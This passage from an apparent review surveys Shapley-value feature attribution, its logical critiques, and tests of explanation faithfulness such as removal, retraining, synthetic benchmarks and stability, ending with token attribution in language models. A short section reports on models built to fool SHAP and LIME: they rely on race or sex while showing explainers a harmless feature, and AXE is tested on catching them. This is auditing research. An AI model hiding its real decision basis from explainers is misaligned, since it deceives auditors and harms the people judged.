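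This is a worst-case result. A rule could be right about nearly every model that training produces and still fail by this standard, because a few contrived models are enough to sink it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. In one family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they find that the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. With n = 2, and a baseline where x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which is 31% of the time. (The printed result omits the condition that x averages zero, but it needs something like it. If every baseline value were 0.9, the signs would differ for only about 1% of the models.)

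### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wines, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different seeds and picked 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time to 20 values within 10% of its range on either side, so that they could compare the scores with the network's true local behaviour.

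One task was recourse, or finding how to change an input to get a better output. This meant determining whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and a higher score counted as evidence for raising it. The other task was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, and a score further from zero counted as evidence that it was. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output at the input), sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

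The recourse result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is β(x − μ), so its sign depends on whether the applicant is above or below the average. If the model's output rises with income, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for it, even though earning more would help. If applicants are spread evenly around the average, the recourse test would therefore do no better than guessing on a linear model. Yet dividing the score by x − μ gives the exact slope. The experiment is still useful, but it refutes only the usual way of reading the sign.

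This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with average values as the baseline than with minimum values. No feature can be below its minimum, so with the minimum baseline the sign of the score always matches the average direction of the effect. The sensitivity task ignores signs, so the near-random results on that task are harder to explain this way.

### Asking the model instead

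Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model on changed inputs until you have the answer. This can take very few runs for one feature. Suppose the score from the lender's model never changes by more than 1 point per thousand dollars of income, and the applicant wants to know whether earning up to five thousand more would change her score by a point or more. Running the model with one, two, three, four and five thousand added will always reveal such a change, because the score can't move a full point and back between two checks.

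The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is feasible for most models, but the applicant can't do it unless the lender gives her access. She also has to choose realistic changes, since there may be no one with a higher income whose other features are all the same as hers.

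The gradient shows how the output responds to very small changes in an input, provided the model has a slope at that point. It can be wrong about larger changes. At x = 0.5 in the quadratic example, the slope is positive, but raising x by 2 lowers the output from 1.75 to −0.25.

### Inferences that hold

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because each feature's slope is the same far from the applicant as it is nearby. A reader who knows the feature's value and its average can calculate the slope from the score, unless the value equals the average, in which case the score is zero whatever the slope is.

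Other restrictions on the model help too. If the lender forces its model never to penalise a higher income, the applicant knows that earning more can't hurt her application. She can infer this from the restriction without seeing any scores. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, even if the functions are curved, a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output would fall, on average, if someone replaced its value with that of a randomly chosen applicant.

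For any model, an exact marginal score other than zero proves that the model uses the feature, because ignored features get a marginal score of zero. However, the model may use the feature only for inputs quite unlike the one being explained.

A zero score is less informative. A feature's effects can cancel at one input, so a zero for one applicant doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. If the features are independent, a zero for every possible input does show this, because the effects can't cancel at every input. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise this inference. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the study, since it requires features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies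 a criterion or doesn't. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion might help in some combinations and hurt in others.

### Features that a decision doesn't need

A second criticism comes from researchers who define explanations using logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a set of features as sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

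One of their examples can be restated as a lending decision. A lender approves employed applicants if they have savings, and unemployed applicants if they have a guarantor. An employed applicant with a guarantor but no savings is rejected. The only minimal sufficient set is being employed and having no savings, so the guarantor is irrelevant to the rejection. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the guarantor still has a Shapley value of 1/8, because having one raises the chance of approval when the applicant's employment status is unknown.

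An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four features, each on or off with equal probability. The output is 1 if x₄ is on and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on, and 0 otherwise.

When all four features are on, the output is 0 because all of the first three are on instead of exactly two. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ guarantees that output whatever x₄ is. Leaving any one of them free breaks the guarantee, since turning it off while the others stay on changes the output to 1. So the first three features form the only minimal sufficient set, and x₄ is irrelevant.

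To find the Shapley value of x₄, we need to know how much it adds at each point in an order:

| How many of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are known | Average output with x₄ unknown | Average output with x₄ known | x₄ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These four situations are equally likely in a random order, so x₄ gets (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 11/64, or about 0.17. The baseline is 3/16 and the output is 0, so the four scores must add up to −3/16. That leaves −23/64 for the other three features, or about −0.12 each, so the irrelevant feature, x₄, has the longest bar on the chart.

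Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards. To see how common the problems are, Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reports a count over all 65,536 functions of four on-off features:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% |
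| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% |

These percentages make the problems look more frequent than they are, because a function counts even if it shows the problem on just one of its 16 possible inputs. Over all functions and inputs, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most about 10% of predictions, and outranks every other feature in at most 0.2%. Trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower.

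### Is relevance the right test?

A defender of Shapley values can reply that relevance is a different question from average contribution. Marques-Silva himself says that Shapley values have "no immediate relationship" with relevance, because they come from axioms that don't involve relevance. x₄ also matters in the example, since if it were off, no change to the other three features could turn the output to 1. Its positive score reflects that. A reader who pays attention to the sign would not name x₄ as a reason for an output of 0, but one who judges by the length of the bars might.

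Huang and Marques-Silva answer that the method's supporters promised more. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. That wording is easy to misread, but the mathematics is fine. The quoted sentence restates the dummy property, which doesn't cover x₄ because x₄ adds something to most sets.

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example in which a feature that determines the output gets a score of zero. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is on. If x₁ is off, it outputs 1.5 when x₂ is on and −0.5 when x₂ is off. For an input with both on, the output is 1 and the baseline is 0.75. Learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it after x₂ lowers it by 0.25, so x₁ scores zero. All the credit goes to x₂, even though changing x₂ has no effect on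 the output when x₁ is on.

The sign of a score doesn't help here. Marques-Silva also shows that changing the two outputs for inputs where x₁ is off can give x₂ any score while x₁'s score stays at zero. Bilodeau and colleagues exploit the same weakness, which is that the scores depend on what the model does for inputs quite different from the one being explained.

So the defence works if the reader wants to know how this input compares with the average one. But many people who ask for an explanation want to know what settled this particular decision, and ranking x₂ above x₁ is the wrong answer to that question.

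The critique has had a mixed reception. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, but in 2024 *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version of a companion paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023). Létoffé and colleagues note that other researchers responded by building importance scores from minimal sufficient sets without using Shapley values.

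### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues want to keep Shapley's rule and blame the value function. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, replace the average output with a simple test:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it always scores zero. In the four-feature example, whichever of x₁, x₂ and x₃ becomes known last makes the set sufficient and gets the credit, so each of them scores 1/3 and x₄ scores zero. In the two-feature example, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores zero.

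The new scores show what settled the decision, but they always add up to 1 instead of to the output minus the baseline. None of them can be negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against an applicant. They can also still spread credit thinly. For example, if any one of ten features would guarantee a decision by itself, each scores 0.1.

Checking sufficiency is also hard, because it means ruling out every possible input that would change the prediction. The group's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if no sampled input with the same values for those features has a different prediction. Sampling makes the calculation fast but weakens the guarantee. If every sampled applicant with a different outcome happened to have a different debt, debt would count as sufficient by itself, even if it were irrelevant in the full model. Marques-Silva and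 colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on a sample may not fully match the model, and Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype in July 2026.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that concentrates on the top five features and equals 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap was 0.84 for the iris dataset, which has four features, and 0.37 for census data with 14. For images of handwritten digits, where each of the 784 pixels is a feature, it was zero to two decimal places. They take this as proof that SHAP's rankings mislead in almost all cases. But that conclusion assumes nuSHAP's rankings are correct, and we should expect two methods that measure different things to disagree. Finding out which ranking is wrong would require a test that doesn't assume either definition of importance.

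## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures work?

SHAP and nuSHAP often rank features differently. We could tell which ranking is right if we could measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Faithfulness is easy to define but hard to measure, and the metrics researchers use can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it. Human labels for the features that ought to matter don't help either, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should show the features that caused it, even if they shouldn't matter. For example, some networks relied on the left and right markers on chest X-rays, so an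 explanation that highlighted those markers would be faithful even though a radiologist would reject it.

Checking whether users make better decisions does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting does not reflect how the model works.

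In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call it a paradox that we need to know how the model behaves to check an explanation, when we want the explanation because we don't know. The paradox applies only partly to Shapley values. Once someone has chosen a value function and a baseline, the exact scores are fixed, and anyone with enough computing power can check whether the software got them right. But there is no agreed answer on whether those scores describe the model well.

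So every test rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so they should get the same explanation.
- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its outputs are similar, so those explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

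They don't endorse all of these, and counterexamples to any of them are easy to find. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere. They therefore think researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, instead of trying to show that methods are unfaithful in general.

### Removing features

The third assumption underlies the most common tests, which remove features and measure how the output changes. If an explanation identifies the features that matter, removing them should have a large effect.

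For a deletion curve, the tester removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records the model's output after each step. A faster fall in output is better. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from a blank input and adds features in the same order, and a faster rise in output is better. Both are still in use. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, measures each curve at 14 points and subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It does this twice, once replacing the removed regions with the clip's average value and once dropping them from the input.

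Two other tests look at a single set of features, R, usually the few with the highest scores. If s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's output depended on R. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low score means R alone keeps the output near its original level.

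Infidelity uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The tester changes the input by some random amount I, uses the scores φ to predict how much the output will fall, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes to the input. In the original lending example, income scored 13 and debt scored 7. Treating income as unknown lowers the output from 70 to 54, a fall of 16, and treating debt as unknown lowers it to 60, a fall of 10. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values differ from the actual falls by 3 points each, so their infidelity is 9. Scores of 16 and 10 would have an infidelity of zero, although they add up to 26 and the applicant is only 20 points above the baseline. This test compares scores with the effect of removing each feature alone, which is not what Shapley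 values measure.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four on-off features. All four are on, the output is 20, and turning off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

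| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. Turning off only the first feature has a far larger effect than turning off any other single feature, but of the two explanations that leave it out of their top two, one scores best on sufficiency and the other on comprehensiveness.

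Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that each test defines it differently. To choose a test, you first have to decide what the explanation claims about the model. A paper that calls its method "faithful" therefore tells readers little unless it names the test.

### When one feature can replace another

Redundancy causes worse trouble, because it can make every one of these tests misleading at once. Take the model

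f = x₁ OR x₂

with both features equal to 1, and let removing a feature mean setting it to 0. The output is 1 and the baseline is 0. Whichever feature comes first in an order adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. Removing either feature changes nothing, and removing both changes everything.

| Credit for x₁ and x₂ | Comprehensiveness of one feature | Sufficiency of one feature | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time |
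|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations get the worst possible score on comprehensiveness and the best possible score on sufficiency. The deletion curve is also the same whichever feature is removed first, at 1 after the first removal and 0 after the second. Only infidelity separates the three, and the explanation that gives no credit to either feature scores best on it.

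This is where the assumption of independent contributions fails, because what x₁ contributes depends entirely on whether x₂ is still there.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies the internal parts of a language model, describes the same problem with two identical circuits joined by an OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the output, so an explanation that names only one passes despite missing half of the mechanism. The paper proposes a completeness test, which removes the same parts from the explanation and from the whole model and checks that they still agree. In the example above, suppose an explanation names only x₁. With x₁ removed, it has nothing left and predicts 0, but the model still outputs 1, which shows that the explanation is missing a feature. However, someone has to choose which sets of parts to remove, because a large model has too many to try them all.

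Another weakness of the usual sufficiency check, which *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls *deletion sufficiency*, is that it only deletes parts of the input and never changes them to something else. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both an income and savings, and rejects someone with an income but no savings. Deleting information from this application can't turn the rejection into an approval, so an explanation that names no features passes the check, even though the missing savings settled the decision.

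With a longer list of features, redundancy can also reverse the ranking that a test favours. Suppose a lender's model takes the largest of ten income columns and adds the points for savings. One applicant has 10 points in every income column and 2 for savings, so the output is 12. The Shapley values are 1 for each income column and 2 for savings. If the tester removes or keeps a single top feature, these are the results:

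| Top feature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| One income column | 12 − 12 = 0 | 12 − 10 = 2 |

Ranking savings first gives better comprehensiveness and the fastest-falling deletion curve, but ranking an income column first gives better sufficiency and the fastest-rising insertion curve, so no ranking is best on all four measures. Someone who ran only the deletion test would take it as confirmation that savings mattered most, even though income accounts for five sixths of the output.

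Diffuse attributions can score poorly on these tests even when they are exactly right. For the lender's model with 81 independent features, removing the top ten lowers the output by only 0.29 out of 1.00, and keeping only those ten lowers it by 0.71. No other ten features would have done better. The poor scores come from how the model spreads its reliance, not from a flaw in the explanation, so the tests are useful for comparing explanations of the same output but of very little use for comparisons across models.

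The two tests together can at least help to show why credit is diffuse. Take the three models that each gave ten features a score of 0.10, and test one feature in each:

| Cause of the small scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one fact | 0 | 0 |
| Ten small independent effects | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All ten features needed together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The explanation is correct in all three rows, but a developer who used either column to grade it would mark it down in two of them.

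### Retraining after removal

Removing features also creates inputs unlike the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unusual. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid this problem. The tester removes the top-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs with those features missing, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. They found that many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing features to remove at random.

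Retraining makes the problem of redundancy worse. Suppose the lender's model uses income from tax returns and ignores the nearly identical income from payslips. A faithful explanation gives all the income credit to tax returns, and removing that column changes the output a lot if the model isn't retrained. But a retrained model learns to use payslips and predicts about as well as before, so the explanation looks worthless. *EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that the tester is then no longer judging the explanation on the model it was supposed to explain.

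Cai and colleagues accept that redundancy distorts ROAR, and they identify negative scores as a second cause. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with negative scores stay in, and these can be very informative. Suppose a model counts stripes strongly towards "zebra" and therefore against "tiger". ROAR removes the stripes from the zebra photos, where their scores are high, but leaves them in the tiger photos, where their scores are negative. Stripes now appear only in photos of tigers, so the retrained model can use them to recognise tigers perfectly.

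One solution is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. In one test of Integrated Gradients, this put the retrained model's accuracy 6% below the result of random removal, whereas ordinary ROAR had put it above. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top features, remove the rest and look for high accuracy. They also replace full retraining with brief further training of the network's last layer. This is 100 times faster with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. Because the rest of the network stays fixed, the test also remains closer to the original model.

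Keeping the top features instead of removing them changed the ranking of methods considerably. Cai and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Under ROAR, with 90% of features removed, all three did worse than random on three image datasets, and Integrated Gradients ranked first among them on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients ranked first every time.

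Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that the new test works, because theory had led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. That argument is somewhat circular, since we would have little need for the test if we already knew which method was most faithful. The fact that the test could also contradict their expectation is more convincing. On SwinT, an image model of a different design, Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from random.

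They suggest cancellation as one explanation. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², moving both inputs from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, and Integrated Gradients gives neither input any credit. Shapley values also give them none, because each input adds 1 when it is changed first and subtracts 1 when it is changed second.

Keeping the top features doesn't solve the OR problem either. An explanation that names only one of two identical columns still passes the test, because that column alone holds all the information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR results depend partly on the structure of the data and the shape of the removed regions, regardless of the explanation's quality, and recommends against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

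### What to put in the gap

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and try to make the altered inputs less misleading. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a model that tells black cats from white cats. Testers often remove pixels by turning them black. Doing this to the most important pixels of a black cat leaves the cat at least as black as before, and the model may become more confident.

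The FUD method keeps the pixels with the highest scores and fills in the rest with a diffusion model, a type of image-generating network. The filling starts as noise, and the diffusion model gradually makes it realistic. Near the end, FUD also pushes the filling away from anything that would support the predicted class, so that the diffusion model doesn't redraw the cat. The tester then checks how confident the classifier still is in that class.

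Zhu and colleagues tested FUD with eleven attribution methods on 1,000 photos. They measured how often a program that detects abnormal images rated an altered photo as more abnormal than a real one. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this happened 90% of the time with ordinary insertion and deletion and 69% of the time with FUD, where 50% is chance. The classifier's confidence also fell more steadily as FUD removed more of the image. On a scale where 1 means that confidence fell at every step, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.22 to 0.69. FUD takes a few seconds of computing per image at each step, whereas blacking out pixels is almost instant.

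This is good evidence that the images are more natural, but weaker evidence that the test is more accurate, because a steady fall isn't always the right result. For the ten income columns, a correct explanation produces a curve that stays flat and then drops sharply. The ranking of methods also changes less than the curves do, at least for the two simplest methods. Integrated Gradients scores higher than the plain gradient on both FUD (0.313 to 0.283) and the ordinary insertion test (0.345 to 0.315).

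Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, replace features with adversarial values instead. They make a copy of the input with small changes chosen to worsen the model's prediction, then copy the changed values into the features they want to remove. They do this once from the highest-scoring features down and once from the lowest up, and measure the gap between the two accuracy curves:

gap = average of [accuracy with lowest removed first − accuracy with highest removed first] ÷ [accuracy with nothing removed − accuracy with everything removed]

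Random scores provide a check on the test itself, because neither order is better and the gap should be zero on average. Hsieh and colleagues found that the gap was generally closer to zero when features were given adversarial values than when they were set to zero or interpolated from their neighbours.

The choice of filling changed which method won. Hsieh and colleagues ran all three versions on images, audio and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), and these methods came out as most faithful:

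| Data | Adversarial values | Interpolated values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Smooth Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio waveforms | Gradient, ignoring sign | Integrated Gradients, ignoring sign | Integrated Gradients, ignoring sign |
| Audio spectrograms | SmoothGrad, ignoring sign | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by location | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
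| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradient × input, ignoring sign | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

The adversarial version never picked the same method as the other two, though for spectrograms it differs from the zeros only in ignoring the sign. (Grad-CAM and its variants highlight image regions using the activity of a late layer in the network.)

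Hsieh and colleagues also ranked the methods twice, once by removing high-scoring features first and once by removing low-scoring features first. The two rankings agreed best with adversarial values in 30 of 48 settings, with interpolation in 10 and with zeros in 8. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a test is unbiased. Adversarial changes follow the gradient, so this test may favour methods that rank features by the size of the gradient. Integrated Gradients never came first in it, though it consistently did in the tests by Cai and colleagues.

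Choosing how to fill in removed features is the same choice that separates marginal from conditional value functions. Filling them in without regard to the remaining features suits marginal scores. Realistic fillings suit conditional scores, because the remaining features then carry information about the missing ones. FUD is a partial exception, since it suppresses evidence for the predicted class. A removal test therefore can't decide between the two value functions, because running it requires choosing one.

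### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build a test case where the right answer is known in advance. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets whose conditional averages can be calculated efficiently, in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. Researchers can therefore compute the true Shapley values and, as *IG2* (2024) describes, measure how strongly a method's scores correlate with them.

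Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) used XAI-Bench to compare five methods. Correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. When correlation was high, the Shapley-based methods did worse than MAPLE, which uses a random forest to find similar examples and fits a linear model to them. Quality also fell as the number of features grew, most sharply for LIME, and exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features.

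If the benchmark's true answer is a conditional Shapley value, software that calculates marginal Shapley values perfectly will still do badly when features are correlated, because it is calculating a different quantity. This result therefore doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, use models that add up separate pieces, each depending on one or a few features. The contribution of each piece is known exactly, so they don't have to define the truth with Shapley values. They argue that a method that fails on these models can't be expected to work on a much more complicated ordinary neural network.

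An earlier evaluation framework by Guidotti used the gradient as the ground truth for artificial models. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object that this is often misleading, because a feature can contribute positively to an output even when raising it further would lower the output. This happens at x = 1.5 in the quadratic example.

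On 2,000 artificial models, every method got worse as the number of features grew, as more features interacted and as each interaction involved more of them. SHAP stayed closest to the truth. LIME seemed to improve with more features, but only because it failed to produce any explanation for many of the harder models. Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models on real data and measured the error on a scale where 0 means that the scores point in exactly the right direction:

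| Dataset and model | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.431 |
| Reoffending, smooth curves | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 |
| Credit risk, smooth curves | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 |

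SHAP leads by a wide margin, but the test favors it, because marginal Shapley values are exact by design when each piece of the model depends on a single feature. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated features, did much worse, with errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on house prices. The result is less surprising because SHAPR credits features for what they reveal about other features, which this test counts as an error.

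The test also can't detect a bad split of a joint effect. If a piece of the model depends on two features, Carmichael and Scheirer add the method's scores for both and compare the total with the piece's true contribution. For x₁ OR x₂, scores of ½ and ½ would pass, as would 1 and 0. SHAP's good results therefore don't show whether it divides credit sensibly among features that work together or replace each other.

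Scores that add up correctly can still be wrong individually. Carmichael and Scheirer compared how faithful the methods were with how closely their totals matched the model's output. The correlation ranged from 0.2 to 1 across the datasets and models, so an accurate total was sometimes very weak evidence that the individual scores were accurate.

For images, *AttributionLab* (2023) designs both the network and the data so that the relevant pixels are known. It measures precision, the share of the credit that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the share of the relevant pixels that get credit. The distinction matters when many pixels are relevant, because a method that credits only a few of them can have perfect precision but poor recall.

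### Predicting the output from the top features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, criticise both kinds of test. Benchmarks for linear models often treat the model's weights as the true explanation for every input and compare only the order or signs of the features. This comparison can't distinguish a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98. They argue that removal tests work so much like SHAP and LIME that the tests tend to share those methods' mistakes.

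An alternative measure, AXE, never alters an input. For each case, it takes the features the explanation ranks highest, finds the other cases in the dataset most similar on those features alone, and guesses the model's output from its outputs for those similar cases. If the guesses are usually right, the features ranked highest are good predictors of the model's output.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to fool SHAP or LIME. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute such as race or sex, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that these methods create, so the methods attributed its decisions to a harmless feature instead. The researchers knew how the models worked, so they knew which explanation was correct. They compared AXE with two removal tests. The first slightly changes the top feature and treats a large effect as a sign of a good explanation, while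 the second changes the other features and treats a small effect as a good sign. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones in all ten trials, compared with seven for the first removal test and three for the second.

This is an advantage for an auditor who suspects deception. But AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If the lender ignores payslip income and uses the identical tax-return income, AXE gives a perfect score to an explanation that names payslips. If it tested only the top feature, it would also give a low score to a correct explanation of a decision that depends on a combination of features.

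### Stability

Some researchers instead check whether explanations stay the same when the input changes slightly. This check uses one model and two similar inputs, unlike checks of whether rankings stay stable after retraining. It follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's second assumption, and the stability it measures is easy to confuse with faithfulness.

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed and added noise to about 70,000 images, then compared the explanations before and after. They kept only the pairs for which the model still predicted the same class, because an explanation should change if the prediction does. Before this filter was applied, the prediction had changed in up to 99% of the pairs in a test, so earlier benchmarks without it may have mistaken a model's sensitivity for instability in its explanations.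 Their measure combines the visual similarity of the two explanations, the agreement between their rankings and the overlap between their top 100 values. Grad-CAM was more stable than the three other methods tested (LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP).

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note that a stable method may consistently credit irrelevant features. An explanation that highlighted the middle of every image would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly. If a lender judges applicants under 30 by their savings and everyone else by their income, two otherwise identical applicants aged 29 and 30 can get the same score for different reasons. The top 100 values are also only 0.07% of all the values in these images, so when credit is diffuse, tiny changes in the attribution scores can replace much of the top 100.

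### How often researchers run these tests

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. While 77% proposed a new method, only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

A language model did the counting, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. The sample is small, so the percentages are approximate. They also reflect what papers claimed, including claims based on tests that redundancy or unnatural inputs could have made unreliable.

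Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 71% had used feature attribution. People chose their method more often because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Nearly a quarter either didn't test faithfulness or assumed it, and 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The most common check, also reported by 44%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility.

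## What changes when the features are words in a language model's input?

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output being explained is usually the probability that the model gives its original answer.

Credit spreads easily in text because a prompt can contain thousands of tokens, many of which repeat or imply one another, and most of which mean little without the tokens around them.

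### A fact stated twice

Suppose a user asks a model when a shop closes and gives it this passage: "The shop closes at six. Parking is free. Customers must leave by six."

The model answers correctly if it has either the first sentence or the last. If a correct answer counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, those two sentences get Shapley values of ½ each and the parking sentence gets zero. A marginal value function wouldn't prevent this dilution, because the model itself can use either sentence.

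Now let the words be the players. Suppose the model needs "closes" and "six" from the first sentence, or "leave", "by" and "six" from the last. With each word standing for 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, the output is

closes × six₁ + leave × by × six₂ − closes × six₁ × leave × by × six₂

The last term is there because both sentences together are worth no more than one. Each term's credit is split evenly among its words:

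| Word | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| "closes" and the first "six" | 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.30 each |
| "leave", "by" and the second "six" | 1/3 − 1/5 ≈ 0.13 each |
| Every other word | 0 |

The first sentence now has 0.60 of the credit and the last has 0.40, only because the first makes its point in fewer words. Deleting any single word would not change the answer.

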